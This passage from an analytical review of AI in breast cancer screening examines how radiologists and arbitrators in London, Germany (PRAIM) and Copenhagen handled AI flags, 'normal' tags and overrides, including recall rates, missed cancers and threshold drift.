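All of the improvement in PPV came from centre 1, where it rose from 17.0% to 20.7% while the recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7%. The centre's arbitration rule probably explains much of this. If both readers wanted to recall a woman, she went straight to the assessment clinic. Judging by the published rates, about 750 women took this route in the human arm, where the second reader could see the first reader's decision, but only about 360 did in the AI arm. A panel therefore reviewed several hundred recalls that would normally have skipped arbitration. Some of the AI's apparent benefit may have come from this extra human review.

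### 93 cancers against 2,307 false flags

The pairs dismissed 2,400 AI flags. The woman had cancer in 93 of these cases (3.9%) and did not in the other 2,307, so recalling all these women would have meant about 25 false alarms for each cancer. The AI arm's actual recalls had a PPV of 20%, or four false alarms for each cancer, so the pairs were clearly better than chance at choosing which flags to uphold.

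Cancer was about half as common among London's dismissed AI flags as among the women whom human arbitration normally recalls. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) audited 5,635 arbitrations in the Coventry, Solihull and Warwickshire service, where the panel recalled 27% of the women and 8.4% of those recalled had cancer.

If the London centres had recalled every woman whose AI flag the pairs dismissed, the recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to 9.2%. The detection rate would have risen from 7.8 to at most 9.8 per 1,000, and the PPV would have fallen to about 11%. A British programme would be unlikely to accept that many recalls, but a Hungarian centre in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) recalled 9.2% of women under ordinary double reading.

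The London results can also be used to compare dismissed AI flags with dismissed human flags. The approximate numbers in this table are calculated from the published specificities.

| Flags the pairs dismissed | Women without cancer | Women with cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human arm: flagged by either human reader | about 2,330 | 56 | 2.3% |
| AI arm: flagged by the AI, with or without the first reader | 2,307 | 93 | 3.9% |
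| AI arm: flagged by the first reader only | about 1,550 | 24 | 1.5% |

A dismissed AI flag was more than twice as likely to be a cancer as a dismissed flag that only the first reader had raised. This suggests that the pairs dismissed the AI's flags too readily, but it doesn't prove it, because an average over all 2,400 dismissals may differ from the marginal PPV. The paper does not break down the dismissed cancers by score.

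If London's rate applied in Stockholm, about 70 of the 1,800 women whom the Stockholm panel dismissed would have cancer. That is three times as many as the Norwegian rate implies. However, London's follow-up was longer, and a human reader also raised some of its 2,400 flags.

### Was the AI pointing at the cancer?

Of the 93 cancers, 13 were screen-detected, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The 13 screen-detected cancers are the clearest mistakes, because the original clinicians had recalled these women on the same mammograms and found the cancer. The other 80 were harder cases, since the original screening had not diagnosed any of them.

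To check whether the AI had boxed the cancers, specialists who took no part in the arbitration looked for each one on the old mammogram, using the later diagnostic images where they could. They could mark the cancer's position for 84 of the 93 women. In 24 of these women, the AI had boxed only the cancer, and in 20 it had boxed the cancer and at least one other area. Four women had more than one cancer, of which the AI had boxed one and missed another. In the remaining 36, all the AI's boxes were in the wrong place.

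The study's main figures count all of these as correct AI flags, because the only criterion is that the AI flagged a woman who had cancer. One argument for counting this way is that a recalled woman has further X-rays and often an ultrasound scan, which might reveal a tumour that the AI had not marked. When the AI flagged an interval cancer in the companion study, it marked at least the correct breast 88% of the time.

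But arbitrators don't know that the woman has cancer. They see that the AI has marked tissue that looks harmless, and if it is harmless, they are right to dismiss the mark. The clinic would not necessarily have found a tumour elsewhere, since many of the Norwegian women with interval cancers after a recall had been recalled for the wrong spot.

Some of the misplaced flags must also be coincidences. The AI drew at least one box on the mammograms of 7% of women without cancer, so it would be expected to flag some women whose cancer it had not detected. Of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers, the AI flagged about 105 but marked the right spot in only about 57. Chance alone would produce 20 to 25 flags among the other 314 or so women, or about half of the 48 misplaced ones. The other half may have occurred because the AI picks up general signs of risk, or because women who are about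 to develop cancer tend to have other suspicious-looking areas in their breasts.

It seems fairer to count a dismissal as wrong only if the AI's flag marked the cancer. By that count, the arbitrators made 48 wrong dismissals, or about 53 if the nine women without a marked position followed the same pattern. Cancers then make up about 2% of the dismissed AI flags, with 45 to 50 false alarms for each cancer. This is close to the 2.3% for dismissed human flags, although nobody checked whether the human readers had been looking at the right spot.

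### Why the pairs dismissed correct flags

The pairs' decisions are hardest to explain for the 24 women in whom the AI boxed only the cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons why the pairs might have dismissed correct flags, but their evidence covers all 93 cases as a group, not these 24 separately.

One possible reason is that the pairs could compare the mammogram with an earlier one, whereas the AI does not analyse earlier images. Three quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. An area that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless, but a slow-growing tumour can also look much the same. Among the 93 women's cases, the pairs said that earlier images had changed their decision in 66% of those that had them (the paper's discussion section gives 71%). They said the same about 60% of all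 AI-arm cases with earlier images, so comparison was only slightly more common as a reason for changing a decision when the pairs were wrong.

The companion study supports the idea that the AI is at a disadvantage when earlier images exist. Among women at their first screen, the AI flagged fewer than the first human reader (7.1% against 11.8%) and found slightly more cancers (10.0 against 9.2 per 1,000). At later screens, the AI still found the most cancers but also flagged more women than the human readers. It would probably raise fewer false flags at later screens if it could compare images across rounds.

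Misplaced boxes are a weaker explanation. The AI drew an average of 1.27 misplaced boxes per woman among the 93 women, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer, and Warren and colleagues think these boxes may have contributed to the dismissals. But in 36 of the 84 women with a known position, the AI drew only misplaced boxes, and these cases alone raise the average. The paper does not report how often the pairs dismissed flags that marked a cancer with and without additional misplaced boxes, which would be a better test.

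The readers did not trust the AI much. Of the 21 who completed a survey after the study, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. Four trusted it moderately, one trusted it very much and one did not trust it at all. Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcifications, the small calcium deposits that are often harmless, and 12 thought it unreliable when earlier images existed. The pairs were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all AI-arm arbitrations. The 87% figure is weak evidence about causes, because a pair that has just dismissed a flag will naturally be dissatisfied with it.

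The arbitrators' low trust in the AI was partly justified, since arbitration in the AI arm included 3,124 AI flags on women without cancer. But the arbitrators, who worked in pairs, did not know the outcomes, so each of the 93 cancers they dismissed would have seemed to them like another false flag. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the research, Xi and Golden (2026) call for work on building trust and making the AI's results easier to explain.

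Trusting the AI more would not help much by itself. If the pairs had accepted more AI flags indiscriminately, they would have recalled about 25 women without cancer for each additional woman with it. They needed information that could distinguish the 93 women with cancer from the 2,307 without it. Warren and colleagues propose several changes that would provide some, such as showing a confidence value for each box, naming the type of abnormality and including earlier mammograms in the AI's analysis. They also suggest telling readers how past cases turned out.

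### How a 17.7% gain became 2.6%

Kelly and colleagues compared the AI with the original readers on mammograms from 115,973 women at five English screening services, including the two London centres, again with 39 months of follow-up. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%. It flagged a quarter of the interval cancers and a quarter of the next-round cancers.

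The researchers then calculated what would happen if the AI replaced the second reader. The cancer detection rate would rise by 17.7%, from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000, at services that arbitrate all recalls, and by 20.2% at services that arbitrate only disagreements. One human reader and the AI would find 231 cancers that two human readers had not flagged, and miss 40 that they had. Most of the additional cancers would matter to the women's health, since 93% were either invasive cancers or high-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts.

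These figures cover only the stage before arbitration, because the researchers could only count the cancers that would reach a panel or a clinic. In the arbitration study, the AI arm had flagged 17.4% more cancers than the human arm before arbitration, almost exactly the gain that Kelly and colleagues calculated. After arbitration, it had found 2.6% more.

Readers of the publicity could easily miss how often arbitrators dismissed cancers that the AI had detected. Matias and Shetty (2026), in *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*, wrote for Google that the AI had identified 25% of previously missed interval cancers, and that arbitrators "occasionally overruled" cancers it had detected. Overruling was rare as a share of all arbitrations, but the arbitrating pairs dismissed 80 of the roughly 105 interval and next-round cancers that the AI had flagged. Fiona Gilbert, a Cambridge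 radiologist and co-author of both papers, addressed the problem more directly in Imperial College London's announcement, written by O'Hare. She said the arbitration work would help the EDITH trial decide how to handle women whom the AI flags and a human reader considers normal.

### What earlier studies assumed about arbitrators

Sharma and colleagues studied a different AI product, Mia, using 275,900 mammograms from Britain and Hungary. They took the common shortcut of reusing the original human decisions instead of live arbitration. Where the AI and the first reader disagreed but no panel had met, the second reader's opinion decided the case, and it always matched the first reader's. The simulation therefore automatically dismissed the AI's flag whenever both readers had cleared a woman and no panel had discussed her.

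Under this rule, only 27 of the 111 interval cancers (24%) and 37 of the 177 next-round cancers (21%) that the AI had flagged were still recalled in the simulation. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that real arbitrators might do better, and described their results as a lower bound on what reading with AI could detect. The London pairs, who could see the AI's boxes, recalled about 24% of the flagged cancers in each group. The AI products and the centres differed, so the close match is partly luck. Even so, the London pairs seem to have recalled few more early cancers than a rule that ignored what the AI had marked.

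In Denmark, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) objected in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* that falling back on the second reader's opinion makes the AI arrangement look too much like ordinary double reading. Their own simulation, which used 249,402 mammograms, assumed that arbitrators would be as accurate as real ones had been when two humans disagreed. Sensitivity hardly changed when the AI replaced the first reader, but fell by about 1.5 percentage points when it replaced the second, who was usually more experienced.

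In London, arbitrators judged AI flags less accurately than human ones, at least for early cancers, whereas this approach assumes equal accuracy. They recalled 41% of the interval and next-round cancers that reached them or the clinic in the human arm, but only 25% in the AI arm, perhaps partly because the AI's additional detections were harder to see. That would also explain why no human had flagged them.

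A group in Western Australia asked how good arbitrators would have to be. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening* (2023) had already simulated reading by one radiologist and an AI on 108,970 screens. In 20,120 of these, the radiologist and the AI disagreed but no real arbitration had taken place. *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* (2024) randomly assigned recall decisions to these screens 1,000 times, while varying the shares of women with cancer and of healthy women that the simulated arbitrators recalled.

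Perfect arbitrators would have raised the detection rate from 6.97 to 7.30 per 1,000. For an improvement to be at least 95% certain, arbitrators would have to recall at least 63% of the interval cancers among the disagreements, even if they recalled every screen-detected cancer. If they recalled 80% of the screen-detected cancers, they would need to recall 91% of the interval cancers. To keep the programme's overall recall rate from rising, they would also have to recall no more than 6.5% of the women without cancer.

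The London pairs fell far short of these targets. They recalled about a quarter of the interval cancers that the AI had flagged, and they upheld 26% of the AI's false flags that reached them. The 26% isn't strictly comparable with the target, because centre 2 also arbitrated women whom both the AI and the first reader had flagged, and pairs were probably more willing to recall those women. But the shortfall on interval cancers is so large that an AI second reader would be unlikely to raise detection in Western Australia if arbitrators there made decisions as the London pairs did.

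### An operating point that went out of date

The balance of 93 to 2,307 depends on the AI's operating point, which the researchers had chosen separately for each centre using 10,000 of that centre's older examinations. Between November 2023 and February 2024, Kelly and colleagues also tested the AI in live clinics at the same two London services, running it on 9,266 women without showing its output to the clinicians.

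The researchers first set the AI's threshold using mammograms from about 2016. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold. The AI's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second, while the first readers now recalled 4.7% at both. The researchers had wanted the AI's rate to stay within two percentage points of the first readers' rate, which they achieved only at the first service.

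New X-ray equipment was one likely cause. In the older data, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% for the older model. Human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of women had changed. The AI still ranked mammograms as well as before, so the fault lay in the score threshold the researchers had set. Given one breast with cancer and one without, picked at random, it would score the one with cancer higher about 98% of the time in both the old data and the new.

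When a new X-ray machine leads the AI to flag more cases, staff also dismiss more flags. A manager who saw only the rising number of overrides might wrongly conclude that staff had come to trust the AI less.

Kelly and colleagues noticed the problem quickly because they were tracking how many women the AI flagged, which is known as soon as the software has read the images. They had no comparably fast way to check whether it was still flagging the right women. The two services found only 73 cancers during the deployment, and the weekly number varied widely. Interval and next-round cancers, which made up most of the wrong dismissals in the arbitration study, would take another three years to appear.

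## Germany: an alert that asks radiologists to reconsider a "normal" reading

In PRAIM, a German study, AI flags went first to the radiologist who had just called the same mammogram normal, rather than to a panel as in Stockholm and London. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who attended 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The sites' 119 radiologists could read each examination in their usual software or in a viewer with built-in AI from the Berlin company Vara. The AI group consists of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used the AI viewer. The other 201,079 women are the control group.

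The AI did not replace either of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. If either found it suspicious, both discussed it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. The software scored each examination and sorted the scores using two thresholds.

| AI score | Share of examinations | What a radiologist using the AI viewer saw |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 57% | A "normal" tag in the worklist, before reading |
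| Middle | 42% | No AI output |
| High | 1.5% | No AI output at first, then an alert if the radiologist called the examination normal |

The "normal" tag is an AI all-clear. The alert, which Eisemann and colleagues call the safety net, is an AI flag that marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion.

### An AI that decides only the clear cases

The product is based on decision referral, in which the AI classifies examinations as normal or suspicious when it is confident and refers the rest to a radiologist. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), which Vara funded, tested this method on old German mammograms.

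When the AI decided every case at two sites whose images it had not trained on, it was less accurate than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. When it decided only the cases it was confident about and radiologists read the rest, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than for the radiologist alone, and specificity was 1.0 point higher. An AI that is less accurate overall can still help if it is more accurate than radiologists on the cases it decides.

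In their simulation, Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI output. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected about half the alerts they saw and sent 5% of the examinations the AI had tagged as normal to consensus. The simulation also left out interval cancers, so it could not show whether the AI would find tumours that both readers had missed.

### Why the alert comes second

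A mark shown during reading can steer a radiologist's attention and judgement. In PRAIM, the alert appeared only after the radiologist had committed to "normal", so it could not influence that first judgement. It could lead the radiologist to add a suspicion but not to drop one.

This protection is only partial, because the "normal" tags are visible from the start. A radiologist who opens an untagged examination knows that the AI was not confident it was normal. This is a weak hint, because only one in 27 untagged examinations in the AI group had a score high enough for an alert. For tagged examinations, a radiologist using the AI viewer sees the AI's assessment before forming their own. Radiologists might also search less carefully if they expect an alert to catch their mistakes, but PRAIM did not measure this.

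### From 3,959 high scores to 204 cancers

| Step | Examinations in the AI group | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Score high enough for an alert | 3,959 | 1.5% of all examinations |
| Alert shown after a "normal" reading | 2,233 | 56% |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 | 38% |

The first drop in the table consists of 1,726 examinations with a high score but no alert. These were not overrides, because the radiologists using the AI viewer had already found something suspicious. Overrides came later. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and in another 536 cases a radiologist accepted the alert but the woman was not recalled.

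The alerts led to 91 confirmed cancers per 1,000 alerts shown, compared with 10 per 1,000 women flagged only by the AI in Stockholm. Part of the difference is that a German radiologist could get an alert about a woman the other radiologist had already flagged. Including Stockholm women flagged by both the AI and one radiologist makes the comparison fairer and raises the Stockholm figure to 32 per 1,000. The German AI's stricter threshold probably explains much of the remaining gap, since only 1.5% of women scored high enough for an alert, while the Stockholm AI flagged 5.7%.

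Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise", which is certainly true of some but unlikely to be true of all. In one of their examples, neither reader saw a 9 mm invasive tumour until the alert appeared. But double reading exists to catch what one reader misses. In the data that Leibig and colleagues used, a single radiologist flagged only about 87% of the cancers that double reading found. If one PRAIM reader missed a cancer and the other flagged it, the woman would have gone to consensus without any alert.

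The control group could help determine how many cancers the alerts added. It included 3,140 examinations that scored high enough for an alert, but nobody saw the alerts. Eisemann and colleagues do not report how many of these women were diagnosed with cancer at screening, but they have published their anonymised data, so other researchers may be able to find out.

### The 1,156 rejected alerts

Nobody has reported what happened to the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected. Some may have been recalled, because the other reader could still have sent their cases to consensus. The number of dismissed alerts therefore lies between 536 and 1,692.

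Eisemann and colleagues say it is unknown whether the rejections were correct decisions or missed chances to find cancer early, and leave the question to a follow-up after two to three years. The researchers' *Code & supporting documents for "Nationwide real-world implementation of AI"* explains that Germany screens women every two years. The last women in the study were therefore due for their next mammogram in early 2025. The University of Lübeck's *PRAIM* project page gives April 2025 as the end of the study, and the university lists the original paper as the project's only publication. As of early December 2026, the team does not appear to have published the follow-up.

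Earlier evidence allows only a rough estimate of how many cancers were among the rejected alerts. If the cancer rate was the same as among women dismissed after a disagreement in Norway (1.3%), there would be about 15. At the rate for dismissed AI flags in London (3.9%), there would be about 45. Both estimates could be too low, because the German alerts were limited to the highest scores. Some of these cancers might have been invisible or not yet present at screening. In Vara's *AI-based prevention of interval cancers in a national mammography screening program*, the researchers judged that radiologists had missed 374 of 2,396 German interval cancers (16%) at screening, and that another 468 had shown minimal signs.

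Recalling every woman whose alert a radiologist rejected would have raised the German AI group's recall rate from 4.4% to at most 4.9%, whereas recalling all the dismissed women in Stockholm or London would have more than doubled the rate there. At the London cancer rate, the extra German recalls would have meant about 25 false alarms for each cancer, and at the Norwegian rate about 76. A programme might accept 25 but probably not 76, so the missing follow-up matters for deciding whether radiologists should be able to reject these alerts on their own.

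### Recalling women whom the AI had tagged normal

Radiologists in the AI group also overrode the AI by sending 8,032 examinations it had tagged "normal" to consensus. This led to 1,905 recalls, and 20 of the recalled women had cancer. The PPV of these recalls was 1.0%, compared with 38% for recalls after an accepted alert.

Cancer should be far more common among the alerts than among the tagged examinations, because the alerts covered the 1.5% of examinations that the AI scored as most suspicious and the tag covered the 59% of the AI group that it scored as least suspicious. The comparison above therefore does not show that the AI is 36 times better than a radiologist at picking whom to recall.

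The added recalls accounted for 16% of the AI group's recalls but only 1.2% of its cancers, and they produced 94 false alarms for each cancer found, compared with 34 in Stockholm. The German "normal" tag is more cautious, covering about 59% of examinations compared with 94% in Stockholm, so recalls made despite it are less likely to find cancer.

Not all of these recalls were deliberate overrides. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, so the reader who raised the suspicion may not have seen the tag. But in at least one case, both readers saw the tag and overruled it, and the woman had a 9 mm invasive cancer.

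The control group gives some idea of what radiologists would have done without the tag.

| Examinations the AI tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| PPV of recall | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Cancers found per 10,000 tagged | 1.3 | 2.3 |

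Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce false alarms, because radiologists are less likely to recall a woman whose examination the AI has tagged as normal. The raw counts do not show this, since the recall rate for tagged examinations was slightly higher in the AI group than in the control group. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the AI group's tagged examinations, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate.

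Automation bias could explain this shortfall, if some radiologists saw the tag and looked less carefully. The evidence is thin because the groups differed in other ways and there were so few cancers that the ratio between the two rates could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.0. If the effect is real, about 16 missed cancers would offset a small part of the alerts' benefit.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading an examination tagged normal, 30 seconds on one without AI output and 99 seconds on one with a score high enough for an alert. The means were 39 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds for all others. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so they can't say how much of the difference was due to the tag. Mammograms that the AI classifies as normal are probably quicker to read even without the tag.

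### Did the AI cause the rise in detection?

In PRAIM, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of recalled women who had cancer (the PPV of recall) was 17.9% with AI and 14.9% without.

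These figures come from a statistical model, and the unadjusted figures differ considerably. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and the control group 6.0. The AI group also had a higher recall rate (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000) and a lower PPV (14.5% against 15.6%). The benefit on recalls and PPV appears only after adjustment, so that finding depends heavily on whether the adjustment was right.

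An adjustment was necessary because the radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. Some read all the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for part of the study, and because it was easier to show everyone's markings at a consensus conference if all the readers had used the same software.

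This habit, which the researchers call reading behaviour bias, moved likely cancers into the control group. The AI had tagged 59.4% of the AI group as normal, but only 53.3% of the control group. Because cancer is so rare, a small imbalance greatly changes the detection rates. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if radiologists used the AI viewer for 66.8% of one kind of examination and 61.7% of the other, the detection rates would differ by 13.6% even if the AI had no effect.

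The researchers learned of the habit while they were still collecting data and had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, based on which radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it normal. They used overlap weighting, which gives the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI.

If two radiologists read 100 tagged examinations together and used AI for 90, each of the 90 would get a weight of 0.1 and each of the other ten a weight of 0.9, so both groups would count as nine examinations. If they had used AI for 50, each group would count as 25. Radiologists who always or never used AI get almost no weight, because their work offers no comparison between reading with and without it. The method removes differences between teams of radiologists and between tagged and untagged examinations,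 but not other differences that affected who used the AI.

The published counts show one such difference. Among untagged examinations, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group scored high enough for an alert. The main model adjusts for the tag but not for these high scores, and an excess of very suspicious examinations would favour the AI group. The imbalance may only reflect differences between sites, in which case adjusting for the radiologists would remove most of its effect.

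The increase in detection stayed at 17.6% when the researchers also adjusted for age, breast density, screening round and supervision by a third radiologist. It was 19.0% when they adjusted for individual readers instead of teams. They also ran a placebo analysis, which replaced the AI with an intervention that should have no effect, and the estimated difference was only 0.8% (−9.9% to 11.6%).

Eisemann and colleagues go too far in concluding from the placebo result that no confounding remained. The analysis kept the model's assumptions about how radiologists chose their software, so it shows that the method can correct for the habit the researchers knew about but cannot rule out one they didn't know about. The interval is also wide enough to be consistent with a bias of several percentage points.

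The alerts provide another check on the modelled increase in detection, because they were the AI's only direct way of increasing the number of cancers detected. Even if all 204 cancers found after alerts would otherwise have been missed, they amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, somewhat below the modelled increase of 1.0. The gap is wider for ductal carcinoma in situ, with 61 diagnoses resulting from alerts, or 0.2 per 1,000 women, compared with a modelled increase of 0.6 from the AI.

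Weighting changes the mix of women, so the two sets of figures need not match exactly. Radiologists may also have used the time they saved on tagged examinations to study the others more closely. But in the model, the AI group also had 29% fewer high-grade invasive cancers, which is hard to attribute to the AI because the study lasted 20 months, less than one screening interval, so the AI could not have reduced these cancers by finding them a round earlier. With many subgroups, the difference could be due to chance, or the two groups could still have differed after weighting.

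The AI probably raised the cancer detection rate, since its alerts revealed at least some tumours that both readers had missed, but the true increase may well be smaller than 17.6%. The benefit to women is even less certain. More than half of the modelled increase was carcinoma in situ, which may never cause harm, and the increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

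Vara funded the study and helped to design it, interpret the data and write the paper. Three authors were Vara employees with stock options, and five others were radiologists who took part in the study as Vara's customers. University researchers did the statistical analysis, and others can check it using the published data and code, which is a better safeguard than most company-funded studies offer.

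### What if nobody read the normal-tagged examinations?

Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a programme in which no radiologist reads the examinations the AI tags as "normal". This would remove 56.7% of the reading. Detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, almost the same increase as when radiologists read those examinations too. The recall rate would fall to 32.6 per 1,000, 15% below the control group's.

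The 16.7% has the same weaknesses as the main result, but the number of cancers missed by skipping the readings does not depend on the weighting. In the AI group, skipping them would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag and avoided 1,885 false alarms. Across both groups, it would have missed 45 cancers, or one for every 5,800 tagged examinations, and avoided 3,022 false alarms.

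If both readers spend the mean of 39 seconds on each tagged examination, the AI group's 154,891 tagged examinations take about 3,400 hours to read, or about 170 hours for each of the 20 cancers found among them. At the control group's detection rate, the reading time would be about 90 hours per cancer. Programmes short of radiologists might find more cancers by using those hours for other work, such as taking a second look at rejected alerts.

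The scenario assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations exactly as they did in the study. But cancer would be more than twice as common among those examinations, which might make radiologists more willing to recall women.

In September 2026, Vara obtained European certification for software that can report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist reads all remaining examinations. Programmes can use the software only where national guidelines allow. The Next Web points out that PRAIM, which Vara cites as evidence, tested AI-supported double reading, not reporting without a radiologist.

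The difference matters for safety monitoring because researchers learned of the 45 cancers only when radiologists read the tagged examinations and recalled the women. Without that reading, they would appear only later, as interval cancers or at the next screening round. Vara says its monitoring system tracks each site's operating point, X-ray equipment, cancer detection and recall rate, and returns a site to full human reading if these move outside set limits.

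The detection rate would be a poor way to tell whether the AI was clearing too many cancers. A typical PRAIM site screened about 40,000 women and found around 250 cancers. If the AI began to wrongly clear twice as many cancers, such a site would find about four fewer, but chance alone can easily change the total by 16. A more direct test would be to have radiologists read a random sample of tagged examinations, but at PRAIM's rate they would need to read about 58,000 to find ten cancers.

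## Copenhagen: radiologists who recall women the AI had cleared

Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, has used AI in routine screening since 18 November 2021. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram and can ask for a recall even if the AI has cleared it. Ilse Vejborg, who heads the programme, gave figures on these recalls in a talk to Danish doctors, *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital* (Vejborg, 2026).

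The region's software, Transpara, scores each suspicious area on a mammogram, and the highest score becomes the score for the examination. If it is low, the AI counts as the first reader and one radiologist acts as the second. If it is higher, two radiologists read the mammogram independently and can look at the areas the AI has marked. Disagreements between two radiologists, or between a radiologist and the AI, go to a consensus discussion that can bring in a third radiologist, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*. A radiologist always makes the final decision on whether to recall a woman.

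This arrangement is more cautious than the one the region had simulated on the mammograms of 114,421 women from 2014 and 2015. In the simulation, the AI alone cleared the lowest-scoring women and recalled the highest-scoring ones, and two radiologists read the rest. Sensitivity was 69.7%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary double reading, and there were 25% fewer false alarms. In a second simulation, the AI decided every case, with its threshold set to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and false alarms rose from 2,107 to 5,825.

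In live screening, the region kept radiologists in charge of both the lowest and the highest AI scores, which gave up about half of the possible reduction in work. Elhakim and colleagues put the reduction in readings at 62.6% in the Copenhagen simulation, compared with 33.5% in the live programme.

### Raising the threshold in May 2022

At first, the AI cleared examinations with a score of up to 5 on a ten-point scale. On 3 May 2022, the region raised the limit to 7, so one radiologist instead of two read examinations that scored above 5 and up to 7. The recall rate was 2.72% between the introduction of AI and this change, and 2.29% afterwards.

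Recalls are likely to fall when a programme removes a reader, because one fewer person can raise a suspicion. But the remaining radiologist is then the only human who can catch a cancer in that band. Vejborg's figures on added recalls combine both thresholds, so they don't show whether the higher limit left more cancers for the single reader to find.

### 14 cancers in 53,438 cleared examinations

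From the start of the deployment to the end of 2022, the programme screened 79,270 women, and the AI cleared 53,438 of them (67%). Radiologists recalled 215 of the cleared women (0.40%), and 14 had cancer.

The PPV of these recalls was 6.5% (approximate 95% confidence interval 4% to 11%), compared with 2.9% for added recalls in Stockholm and 1.0% in Germany. One likely reason is that the Danish radiologists overrode the AI less often, recalling 0.40% of cleared women compared with about 1.2% in the other two studies. Danish programmes aim to keep their overall recall rate below 3%, so their radiologists may need stronger grounds for any recall.

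The added recalls made up about 11% of all recalls. If the programme detected cancer at the same rate throughout 2022 as it did up to October, the 14 cancers were about 2% of the total.

Radiologists did about 3,800 readings for each of the 14 cancers they found among women the AI had cleared. Among the women it had not cleared, they found a cancer for every 80 or so readings, on the same assumption about the overall detection rate. Vejborg says a reading takes up to three minutes. The 3,800 readings would take about 64 hours at one minute each and 190 hours at three minutes each.

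The recalls also take radiologists' time. Vejborg estimates that one assessment, with its clinical examination, ultrasound and possible biopsy, takes as much work as 30 to 50 single readings. Counting all 215 assessments raises the work per cancer found to the equivalent of about 4,300 to 4,600 readings. Most of this work is still reading mammograms, because the radiologists recalled so few of the women.

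A second radiologist would probably have found a few more cancers in the cleared group. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which used mammograms from the Region of Southern Denmark, sensitivity was 63.7% for the first reader and 73.9% for double reading with arbitration. If the same ratio (86%) held in Copenhagen, two readers would have found about 16 cancers instead of 14. Finding the additional two would have required another 53,438 readings. The estimate of 16 could be too low, because cancers that the AI scores as normal may also be unusually hard for people to see.

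The opposite change, leaving cleared mammograms unread, would have missed the 14 cancers and spared 201 women a false alarm. Elhakim and colleagues simulated a similar scheme in Southern Denmark, using a different AI product. The software cleared the lowest-scoring examinations, recalled the highest-scoring ones and left about half for ordinary double reading.

The scheme missed some of the cancers that radiologists had originally found, but it caught a larger number of interval cancers, so sensitivity rose by 1.3 percentage points. Since two radiologists still decided the middle group as before, the gain must have come from automatic recalls. Copenhagen doesn't allow automatic recalls, so if its radiologists stopped reading the cleared mammograms, it would miss cancers like the 14 without catching extra interval cancers to offset them.

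Both Southern Danish studies reused old human readings, and the region does not appear to have published override figures from live screening.

### What the earlier mammograms revealed

All 14 cancers had appeared or changed since the woman's previous mammogram. Vejborg points out that radiologists, unlike the AI, can compare the two mammograms. Arbitrators in London had mostly used earlier images as a reason to dismiss flags, whereas radiologists in Copenhagen may have used them as a reason to recall women.

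The finding does not establish that earlier images made the difference, because if a woman's previous screen was normal, almost any cancer at the next one will be new or will have grown. The same is probably true of most of the cancers that the AI did not clear. To test whether the earlier images mattered, researchers would have to ask radiologists to read the 215 mammograms again without those images, mixed in with other cleared examinations, and count how many of the 14 cancers they still recalled. It would also help to know how many of the 201 false alarms involved a new or changed area.

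At least one cancer from the earlier simulation suggests that the AI has weaknesses besides missing history. AuntMinnieEurope's *Copenhagen study confirms AI's value in breast screening* shows the mammogram of a 56-year-old woman with a spiculated mass, a lump with lines radiating from its edge that is a typical sign of cancer. Radiologists had found the mass at screening, but the AI marked nothing and scored the examination 3.73, low enough to be cleared under either threshold the region later used.

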